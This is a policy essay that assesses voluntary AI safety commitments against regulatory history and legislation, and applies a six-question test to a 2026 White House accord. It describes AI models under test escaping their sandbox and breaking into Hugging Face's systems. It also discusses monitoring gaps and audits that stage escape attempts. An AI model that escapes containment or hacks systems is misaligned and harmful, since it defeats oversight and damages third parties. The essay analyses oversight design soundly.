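Anthropic's recent changes to its capability thresholds mostly seem to make them harder to reach. Its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team. Since May 2026, a model reaches the threshold only if it can replace the rare specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit.

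The company has also revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since February. In July 2026, Anthropic decided that a model would not reach this threshold merely by making progress dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. If a chip shortage would have halved the speed of progress, and AI tools doubled it again, overall progress would look normal and this part of the threshold would not apply. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, which a steady overall pace doesn't suggest. That is a sensible reading of the goal, but it also means that a model could be doing a great deal of AI research before the threshold applied. (A separate part of the threshold covers models that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost.)

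A published explanation makes such changes much easier to assess. Stelling and colleagues criticised xAI and Google DeepMind for weakening their frameworks without a clear justification. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as speeding up AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, and then removed the numbers and dates. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them, so outsiders can dispute those reasons, as they did in February, without having to guess them.

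An explanation doesn't prevent a company from changing a rule at the last moment. Anthropic's policy allows the company to publish a new version on the day that version takes effect. A developer could promise that any weaker rule will apply only to models whose training hasn't started. It could still revise its rules as it learns, and tighten them immediately, but it would give up most of its freedom to escape a commitment. If the old rule turned out to be bad, the company would have to follow it for one more model, which might mean an unnecessary delay of several months.

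## Outside checks and penalties

If a company interprets its own promise, judges whether it has kept it and can rewrite it, one remedy is to have outsiders check compliance and to penalise breaches. Researchers have measured pollution and accidents in older industries under voluntary programmes with and without outside checks. Outside checks helped less than one might expect, because their effect depended largely on what the checkers examined and whether anyone had to act on a bad report.

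### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members made most of the country's chemicals, launched a programme called Responsible Care. Companies had to adopt it to belong to the association.

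The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, most of which were activity commitments. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could arguably satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to verify the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in its first decade the association never expelled a member for falling short.

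*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. It covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies, using a government database to which American factories must report their toxic emissions. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each factory's emissions with what they would expect from its size and branch of the industry.

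Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and in the main comparison they improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter test, which compared each company with itself over time, found no significant difference, but its result depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a typical member could truthfully report good progress. However, progress sped up after 1990 only among companies outside the programme.

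King and Lenox suggest two reasons. Companies with poor records gain the most from sharing a group's good name, so the programme may have attracted such companies. And once a company has joined, it can do less than it promised if outsiders can't tell.

### Separating the programme from its members

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, so members and non-members may differ before it starts. Researchers call this self-selection. Suppose members cut their pollution by 4% a year and non-members by 6%. The programme doubled the members' progress if they had old plants and would have managed only 2% on their own, but the same figures would appear if they would have managed 6% and the programme slowed them down.

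In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve this problem by using the fact that a company joined the programme with all its plants, even if the pressure to join came from only one of them. For example, local politics in New Jersey might have led Dow Chemical to join, which would also have enrolled its plant in Louisiana. The Louisiana plant would then be a fairer test case, because it joined for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. The method assumes that nothing Dow learned in New Jersey made pollution cheaper to cut in Louisiana.

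In an early draft, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found no average reduction in pollution per employee. A few versions of the analysis showed a 7% to 9% increase in air pollution. In their final paper, published in 2013 and covering 3,278 plants, they estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, enough to cancel nearly four years of the average decline. The size of the estimated effect evidently depends on the data and method, but they did not find in either version that membership reduced pollution on average.

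The same researchers found a much more favourable result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3% reduction. The estimate fell to 0.66 when they instead matched member plants with similar non-member plants, but even that reduction would have saved about $180 million a year.

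One plausible explanation for the contrast is that the two harms fall on different people. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its staff, so managers want to prevent it and may mainly need to learn how. Pollution mostly harms other people. If this is right, unenforced promises in AI should work best against harms to the developer, such as a model damaging the company's own systems, and worst against harms to strangers.

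The programme may also have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that after the industry set up its self-regulatory body, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other companies. If accidents really became rarer, investors and the public may have had good reason to be reassured. But the companies also got this benefit for pollution promises that seem to have achieved little.

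### What certification added

By 2002 Responsible Care was losing its purpose. Only 25% of the programme went beyond what regulations required, down from 87% in 1988, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest. Few outsiders supported or recognised it, and some called for independent oversight. After a heated debate, the association made outside certification mandatory from 2005.

This allowed researchers to compare members with other companies before and after the change. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on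 the frequency or severity of accidents.

Certification may still have done some good, because accidents are rare and even a large study can miss a modest improvement. But there are two good reasons to expect little from it. First, certifiers checked companies against the programme's own requirements, which were mostly about procedures. An auditor could confirm that a factory had a plan for reducing waste without confirming that the plan reduced much. Second, by 2005 regulations also covered most of what the programme required, so certifiers were largely checking things companies already had to do.

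American nuclear power operators had a stronger arrangement. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which assesses their plants, and Joseph Rees, who studied it, concluded that it had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox point out that a government regulator backed the institute. Twice, the institute gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry was also small, and regulation limited competition between its companies. AI also has few leading developers, but they compete fiercely.

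From this contrast, King and Lenox cautiously concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". A trade association has a reason to protect its members, and antitrust law often limits how far it can punish them. Outsiders need good data to punish members fairly. King and Lenox could study chemical companies only because the law required factories to report their emissions, and they doubted that a similar study would be possible in many other industries.

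### Early and late joiners in the Climate Challenge

In 1993 President Clinton announced a plan to return American greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, and his administration considered tradable permits. Electricity companies, which were among the largest emitters, responded by negotiating a voluntary programme, the Climate Challenge, with the Department of Energy. The department acknowledged that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation". The programme ran from 1995 to 2000. Each company chose its own target and reported on it every year, but faced no penalty for missing the target or leaving the programme.

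Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, followed 132 large electricity companies, of which 62 joined in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 stayed out. Because companies chose whether to join, they first estimated how likely each one was to join early, join late or stay out, from facts such as its spending on pollution controls and the environmental voting record of its state's members of Congress. They then tested whether these probabilities helped explain the company's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity.

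Members as a group did no better than non-members. Early joiners cut their emissions significantly more than companies that stayed out, but late joiners did not. Delmas and Montes-Sancho put the reduction at 14.1% for early joiners and 1.6% for all members. These figures are doubtful, because an example in the same passage has an early joiner's emissions falling by about 70%, from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour. The finding that early joiners cut emissions more than late joiners is more reliable than the percentages.

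Early joiners were already different when they signed. They had spent more on pollution controls, faced more political pressure and were better known. The department had also suggested that they might later receive credit for their cuts under a mandatory scheme, and that prospect favored companies that already had cuts to record. The statistical correction reduces this problem but may not remove it, since a company already planning to cut emissions had good reason to sign early.

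Late joiners had spent less on pollution controls than the companies that stayed out. By the time they joined, staying out had become embarrassing. A campaign group put one company, Virginia Power, on a list of the worst polluters partly because it had not joined. Signing was an easy way to avoid this kind of criticism, and it carried no obligation that anyone would enforce.

The first companies to sign the White House commitments also scored higher than later signers, though only on disclosure. The Climate Challenge gives regulators a reason to look most closely at companies that sign a promise after it has become popular.

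### How AI companies respond to outside findings

Developers have already accepted some outside testing. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls it critical to AI safety. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, recommends it "where appropriate" as a supplement to internal teams, which leaves developers to decide when to use it.

Developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Developers carried out 68% of the evaluations internally. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly in the rest, and some received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate. This funding gives an evaluator a reason not to offend its client, though it doesn't prove bias.

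The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, asked whether companies act on what outsiders find. Stephen Casper and three colleagues went through 449 reports that government institutes, universities and independent evaluators had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They narrowed the findings down in stages:

| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
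| Distinct findings about leading models | 1,120 |
| Possible safety hazards in an identifiable model or company | 211 |
| Those that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific, proportionate public response | 25 |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 (86%) |

The study counted a response only if the company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and credited the finding for it. If a company quietly fixed a flaw, the finding would still be among the 154, and the company might have good reason to keep quiet if attackers could still exploit the flaw elsewhere. The study therefore shows that outsiders could confirm a qualifying response to only about one in seven findings, not that companies ignored the other 86%.

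Casper and colleagues found that 40 of the 211 possible hazards had some effect on government policy, but only one case involved binding action. They compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up.

How companies respond to outside tests matters as much as the tests themselves. If evaluators find 80% of serious flaws and companies fix 20% of those, outside testing removes 16% of the flaws. Perfect testing would raise this only to 20%, but if companies fixed 60% of what the same tests found, it would rise to 48%. A regulator with a limited budget might therefore do better to require companies to answer each serious finding in writing within, say, 30 days than to pay for more tests.

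### Deception law and the suits against OpenAI

A voluntary promise can have legal force in the United States. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and most states have similar laws. The commission has used Section 5 against companies that broke their own privacy policies. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the commission accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order.

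Penalties for misleading promises work best when the promises influence what people buy. A parent might choose a chatbot because its maker calls it safe for children. Few customers choose one because its maker promises to protect the model's weights from theft, even though a theft could harm many people who never used the product. A company can also avoid penalties by making vague promises, since it is hard to prove that a promise to "consider" a safeguard misled anyone.

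Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

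Other plaintiffs rely less on what OpenAI told its customers. California sued the company on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI and four other developers to block further work on the most advanced models. They sued under California's laws against unfair business practices and cited warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

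If courts accept these arguments, a developer could be liable for weak safeguards even if it never promised better ones. That would make vague promises less useful as a legal defence. But lawsuits are slow, and most begin after someone has suffered harm.

### Laws that enforce a developer's own framework

California and New York have chosen a more direct method, by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and then follow it.

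California's SB 53 places its strictest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must report on the catastrophic risks of new models and notify the state of serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Most of the White House promises did not cover this stage of development.

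The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well a company follows its framework. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. A company can be fined just for failing to follow its own framework.

SB 53 gives a court some power over what a framework means. When critics accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards it had promised, OpenAI answered with its own interpretation of its framework. The attorney general could take such a dispute to a judge, but the judge could do little if the framework left the decision to the company's executives.

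Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. An analysis for the California Assembly records that they dropped a requirement for independent audits and exempted misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith. Another analysis, for the California Legislature, says they also lowered the maximum fine from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made the summaries about internal use confidential. Companies must disclose whether outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they don't have to use any. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a developer meets the reporting duty if its system cards already contain the required information, so that part of the law mostly requires leading developers to continue what they already do.

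Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a revised version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). She had objected that the first version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the revision brought most of the text into line with California's SB 53 but added provisions of its own on incidents, ownership, penalties and oversight. Large developers will have to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks (Davis Polk, 2026).

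The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that it complies.

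| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

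The difference between the Californian and European fines could determine whether a developer profits from breaking a promise. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $20 million by skipping a promised test and releasing its model a week early. If California had a 50% chance of catching the developer, a $1 million fine would cost it $500,000 on average, so it would still profit. The largest European fine for a company with worldwide revenue of €20 billion would be €600 million. Even a 10% chance of paying that would cost the company €60 million on average, more than it would gain by skipping the test.

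These sums leave out bad publicity, legal fees and the possibility that a court would count several violations. They also assume the highest fine, which regulators seldom impose. Still, $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company under SB 53's strictest rules, and much less for the leading developers.

### When enforcement rewards weaker rules

If the state punishes companies for breaking rules they wrote themselves, companies can best protect themselves by writing rules that are hard to break. Suppose a developer's framework contains 20 specific promises, each with an independent 5% chance of an accidental breach in a given year. The developer would average one breach a year and have a 64% chance of at least one. Cutting the list to five promises would lower that chance to 23%, and changing every "will" to "may consider" would lower it to nearly zero.

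Higher fines for breaking safety commitments give a company more reason to keep the ones it has made, but also strengthen its incentive to make fewer. A company with a demanding framework could pay millions for a small lapse while a less careful rival that had promised almost nothing paid nothing.

It is too early to tell how strong this effect is in AI. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it gave other reasons for the change, and most frameworks were already vague before any law enforced them. In the experiment reported in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025), participants pledged their own emissions targets, which the group approved by majority vote, and in some versions those who missed their targets paid a financial penalty. The agreements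 did not reduce emissions. People playing a game are a rough guide to AI companies, but the result is a reason to be wary of relying on penalties when those who face them also choose the target.

The usual remedy is a law that sets minimum content for every framework and lets companies promise more. Once a framework was down to that minimum, weakening it further would not reduce the company's obligations.

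The effect of a minimum standard depends largely on what it requires. SB 53 lists subjects that a framework must address, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, outside evaluators and internal use, but a company mostly has to describe its own approach to each one. If it wrote that it uses outside evaluators "where appropriate", the state could punish it only for failing to follow that very flexible rule. The European code is more demanding. Its signatories must assess four named dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. In most cases they must also bring in independent evaluators.

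Like any detailed rule, a floor can require the wrong safeguard or go out of date. Companies may also treat the minimum as all they need to do. The amended RAISE Act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking powers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If those powers extend to the content of frameworks, the department could raise an outdated standard without waiting for a new law.

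Lawmakers could also fine a company for hiding a breach of a promise that goes beyond the legal minimum, but not for a breach that it reports promptly and corrects. If the law required two security tests a year and a developer promised monthly ones, it would not risk a fine for missing one month as long as it promptly reported and corrected the lapse. Regulators would need to watch for companies that reported the same breach every year.

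Even the sponsors of these state laws don't think they are enough. On 3 September 2026, five legislators from New York, Illinois and California urged developers to agree immediately on how to pace the development of more capable models (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The agreement would again be voluntary, but third parties could verify it. The legislators stressed that it would not replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

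### The unpublished federal framework

The federal government can keep a model off the market, which is a much stronger penalty than a $1 million fine. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before their release. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reported that participation was voluntary and that the White House denied it was overseeing all new models. The order ruled out any mandatory licence.

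Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use. On 26 June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Sam Altman said the company had planned an open launch but had limited access at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these events made the scheme voluntary in name only. The centre is a liberal think tank that often criticises the administration, but its argument is persuasive because a company that has just seen a rival's models disappear from the market is unlikely to refuse a request to delay its own. The centre also accepts that the government may have had legitimate security reasons for acting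 against Mythos.

A credible threat of this kind could make promises under the scheme far more effective than Responsible Care or the Climate Challenge. The government could also use it for purposes unrelated to safety. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told O'Brien he was concerned about the discretion the order gave to the director of the National Security Agency, and feared that the government could "weaponize" it against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic.

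Outsiders can't tell whether the government's reviews are thorough or a formality. The administration reportedly completed the detailed framework in early August but declined to publish it. The public therefore doesn't know which tests the government runs, what result would block a release, or what a company must do to fix a problem. A review that forced a developer to add safeguards could look the same from outside as a formality, because in both cases the company delays its model for a few weeks and then the government approves it.

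The framework may also miss some of the risk even if the reviews are thorough. Under the order, reviews take place before public release, so they would probably not have covered the unreleased prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework. The letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) posted, has signers from across the political spectrum, including Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for national security, but wanted it to disclose the standards, requirements and structure. The government could do this without revealing any test questions. Even a yearly count of the models it reviewed and the developers that had to add safeguards before release would give outsiders some evidence of whether the reviews change anything.

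## A test for regulators, tried on the 2026 White House accord

Regulators usually have to judge a company's promise before anyone can measure what it has achieved. They can do so by asking six questions. A promise that fails certain questions is cosmetic, however well it does on the others.

| Question | Pass | Fatal failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is the harm, and what steps lead to it? | The regulator can describe a chain of events from the model to the victim | Nobody can name a harm that the promise addresses |
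| 2. Which of those steps does the promise cover? | It blocks or weakens a step on most routes to the harm | It covers no step, or leaves an equally easy way round |
| 3. What would the developer have done anyway? | A noticeable part of the work is new, or an existing safeguard becomes noticeably less likely to lapse | Nothing would change |
| 4. Does the measure track the harm? | A better result means less harm, and a bad result changes what the developer does | The developer can get a good result without affecting the harm |
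| 5. Who interprets the promise and who can change it? | An outsider could show that the developer had broken it, and the developer can't weaken it just before it applies | The developer can choose an interpretation that requires almost nothing |
| 6. Who checks, and what follows a breach? | Someone independent checks, and a breach costs the developer more than it saves | None |

A commitment that fails only the sixth question is still substantive, because keeping it would noticeably reduce the risk even if nobody checks. It is also unreliable, so a regulator can welcome it but shouldn't drop a planned rule because of it.

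The other failures can make a promise worthless because the regulator multiplies the answers. Suppose a promise covers routes that account for 60 of 100 units of harm. The safeguard prevents half of those, or 30. If the developer would have prevented 20 anyway, the promise adds 10. If there is a 70% chance that the developer will keep it, the regulator should expect 7. A zero at any earlier stage makes the result zero, but a low number only reduces it. The regulator should decide how many units it needs before calculating, or it may be tempted to pick a cut-off that gives the answer it wants.

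The regulator can answer the first, second and fifth questions mostly from the text of the promise. The developer should have to supply evidence for the third and fourth, since it has the budgets and test results. A regulator with little time could start with the fifth question, because vague wording is often enough to show that a developer could keep the promise without reducing the risk.

### The accord and its deadlines

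President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which both have frontier safety frameworks, did not sign. The accord's title refers to "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #83* (2026).

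The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. It commits each company to four layers of controls and audits, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026):

1. The company will have robust internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
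2. An internal team will ensure that the controls operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors will receive reports from all of these people and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve.

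The accord set no dates. On 3 December the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the government's AI task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and they agreed on five deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The right-hand column of the table gives the least a company could do to meet each one.

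| Deadline | Promise | The least that would keep it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Give existing staff a new title |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Sign a contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Publish a plan |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Write down what the company already does |
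| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a committee of independent directors to meet and check whether the company is keeping the accord | Try to arrange a meeting |

The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the companies must draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December. The wording on the board committee is especially weak. The White House wrote only that each company "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

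A company could therefore meet all five deadlines without changing how it trains, tests or releases its models. The accord also requires the controls to be robust and the company to fix the problems it finds, but it sets no deadlines for these requirements.

### Which steps the accord covers

The accord covers several harms, and a regulator would need to test it separately against each one. Hacking by the models themselves is a good place to start, because the accord mentions it explicitly and it had already happened several times in 2026. In the Hugging Face case, the main steps were roughly these:

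1. The developer gave capable models tools and a task that rewarded breaking into systems.
2. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have.
3. The models escaped from their sandbox.
4. Nobody noticed in time to stop them.
5. The models broke into another company's systems.

The accord does best on the fourth step. Its first layer requires monitoring, and OpenAI believes its current monitors would have caught the models in time. Controls that "ensure" models don't hack would also have to cover the third and fifth steps. None of the layers limits the tasks developers may set or requires them to keep safeguards on during a test.

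The accord also leaves unclear whether its monitoring covers testing. The monitoring applies "during training and deployment", and a company could argue that testing an unreleased prototype is neither. The models that attacked Hugging Face were in a test of this kind. A sensible reader would probably include testing, since the clause on hacking makes little sense without it. The companies could remove the doubt by adding the word "testing".

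For hacking, then, the accord passes the first question and partly passes the second. It does worse on the theft of model weights, which none of the four layers mentions. A company could treat theft as part of cybersecurity or leave it out. The December deadlines did not settle such questions. The government has not yet fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

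### How much of it is new

Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies already take some of the steps in some form or have promised them before. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the European code of practice, which in most cases requires independent evaluators, so the promise to hire an auditor may add little for them. Meta refused to sign the code, so the promise could change more at Meta.

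OpenAI's monitoring shows why a regulator needs to know when a developer adopted each control. The company extended its monitors to cover tests in response to the Hugging Face break-in. If it now listed those monitors among the controls it adopted under the accord, it would be claiming credit for something it had its own reasons to do. The accord might still make OpenAI less likely to remove the monitors once the incident is no longer in the news.

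A regulator could ask each company which of the four layers it already had on 28 September and request documents from that time as proof. Until the companies answer, a partial pass is a fair grade, with Meta probably closer to a full pass than OpenAI.

### Controls that operate as intended

The internal team and the outside auditor would both check whether the controls are "operating as intended", which means comparing them with the company's own design. Suppose a company designs a monitor to examine one in ten of its agents' runs. If the monitor reliably does so, the auditor can truthfully report that it is operating as intended, even though nobody has looked at the other 90% of runs. Outside certifiers in the chemical industry had a similar problem because they mostly checked companies against the industry programme's own procedures.

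The accord is stronger on what happens after someone finds a problem. The 2023 White House promises didn't explain how test results would affect a company's decisions, whereas the accord requires the company to fix what its team and auditors find. But it doesn't require the company to stop using the model in the meantime, and the company could decide that a small change counts as a fix.

There is some evidence that finding problems was not OpenAI's main difficulty. On the day of the accord, *The New York Times* reported that staff had raised concerns about the cybersecurity of OpenAI's models months before the break-in and that nobody had acted on them, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In emails the newspaper saw, executives called for faster testing. A new internal team might have raised the same concerns with no more success,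 unless it could stop a test itself or appeal to directors who could. The board committee could help if it is independent of the executives and meets often.

The accord therefore fails the fourth question for now. Good controls would reduce the risk, and audits would help keep them working. But the accord sets no standard for the controls, so a company with poor ones could still pass an audit.

### The company's power to decide what it has promised

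The same gap makes the accord fail the fifth question. Each company decides what counts as robust controls and sets its own minimum standards. It also chooses the auditor and can limit what the auditor examines. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She warned that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour.

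The company can also decide when the audit ends because, as Stan noted, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that hired an auditor on 31 December 2026 and received the first report in 2029 would have kept its promise, even though the models in the report would be long out of date.

As worded in early December 2026, all four layers of the accord fail the test, because the least demanding interpretation requires almost nothing that would reduce the risk of hacking. A company that reads the accord generously could still make its models much safer, but a regulator can't count on that.

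The first layer could still pass if the standards due on 31 January require controls to stop a stated share of attempted break-ins. But a regulator would need to see the standards, and the companies have promised only to have them in place, not to publish them. Companies that want credit for good standards have a reason to publish them anyway.

### What happens if a company breaks its word

The White House announced no way of enforcing the accord. Rugaber and colleagues reported that Trump called it "morally binding". He was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He told reporters that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency with the most experience with companies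 that break public promises.

Trump also promised that day that the government would not limit the development of AI, so companies have less reason to fear that he would support a law if they did badly. The government can pressure developers in other ways, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic in June, but it hasn't linked them to the accord.

The deadlines make some checks easy. On 1 January a journalist can ask all six companies to name their auditors, and a company with no answer would be embarrassed. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor might also be sued under laws against deception. But these checks apply to the promises that are easiest to keep. The accord fails the sixth question, and would fail it even with precise terms.

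### Rewriting the auditor promise

The auditor promise could pass with different terms. The version below deals only with hacking by models, and its numbers are illustrative.

1. By 31 December 2026, the company will hire an outside auditor to find out whether its controls stop its models from breaking into computer systems without permission. The audit will cover training, testing, internal use and public release.
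2. The auditor must have staff with experience of testing advanced models. It must not have helped to design the controls, and it may not sell the company anything else during the contract or for two years afterwards. The company can't dismiss it because of its findings.
3. In each audit, the auditor will stage 60 escape attempts during ordinary training, testing and internal use, at times of its own choosing. The company passes if its controls stop every attempt before it reaches an outside system.
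4. The auditor will publish its first report by 30 April 2027 and another every six months. Each report will describe its methods, its main findings and anything it didn't examine. The auditor may withhold details that would help an attacker, but will give them to the government.
5. If the company fails, it will not let any unreleased model use tools until it passes a new set of 60 attempts.
6. The auditor will decide whether the company has kept this promise. The company can tighten the terms at any time, but weaker terms will apply only to models whose training starts at least 90 days after it publishes them.
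7. The company will sign these terms as a contract with the government and pay $50 million for each week in which it breaks them.

To stage an attempt, the auditor could instruct a model to leave its sandbox and enter a decoy system that the auditor runs. If the controls stop all 60 attempts, the regulator can be about 95% confident that they stop at least 95% of such attempts, because controls that stopped exactly 95% would stop all 60 only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Real escapes may be harder to catch than staged ones, so the auditor should keep changing its methods.

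Even controls that stop 99% of attempts would fail this test 45% of the time, and the company would then have to stop some of its work for little reason. A longer test would be fairer. If the auditor staged 93 attempts and allowed one miss, the regulator would have the same confidence, and controls that stop 99% of attempts would pass about 76% of the time.

The penalty needed to deter a company depends on how much it could gain by breaking the terms and how likely it is to get caught. If breaking them earned it $20 million a week and the auditor had a 50% chance of noticing, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million a week to remove the expected gain. A regulator would need better estimates of both numbers, and might need a larger penalty for the richest companies.

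The new terms reduce the company's discretion without telling it how to build its controls. It could use automated monitors, stronger sandboxes or a method not yet invented, as long as the controls stop the attempts. The terms are also likely to be additional, because a company probably wouldn't suspend some of its work and let an outsider stage break-ins unless it had promised to.

If a developer refused to sign, a regulator could still learn from its reasons by asking about each term separately. A company might have a good technical reason to object to staged escapes during a long training run, but it would have a harder time justifying an objection to a date for the first report.

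### The auditors' own interest

Some of the most detailed criticism of the accord comes from people who sell audits. Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which, as her article discloses, offers the kind of AI assessments she recommends. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent reviews of assessors' work. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) makes a similar case, arguing that a credible market protects the public and protects careful auditors from cheaper, less careful rivals.

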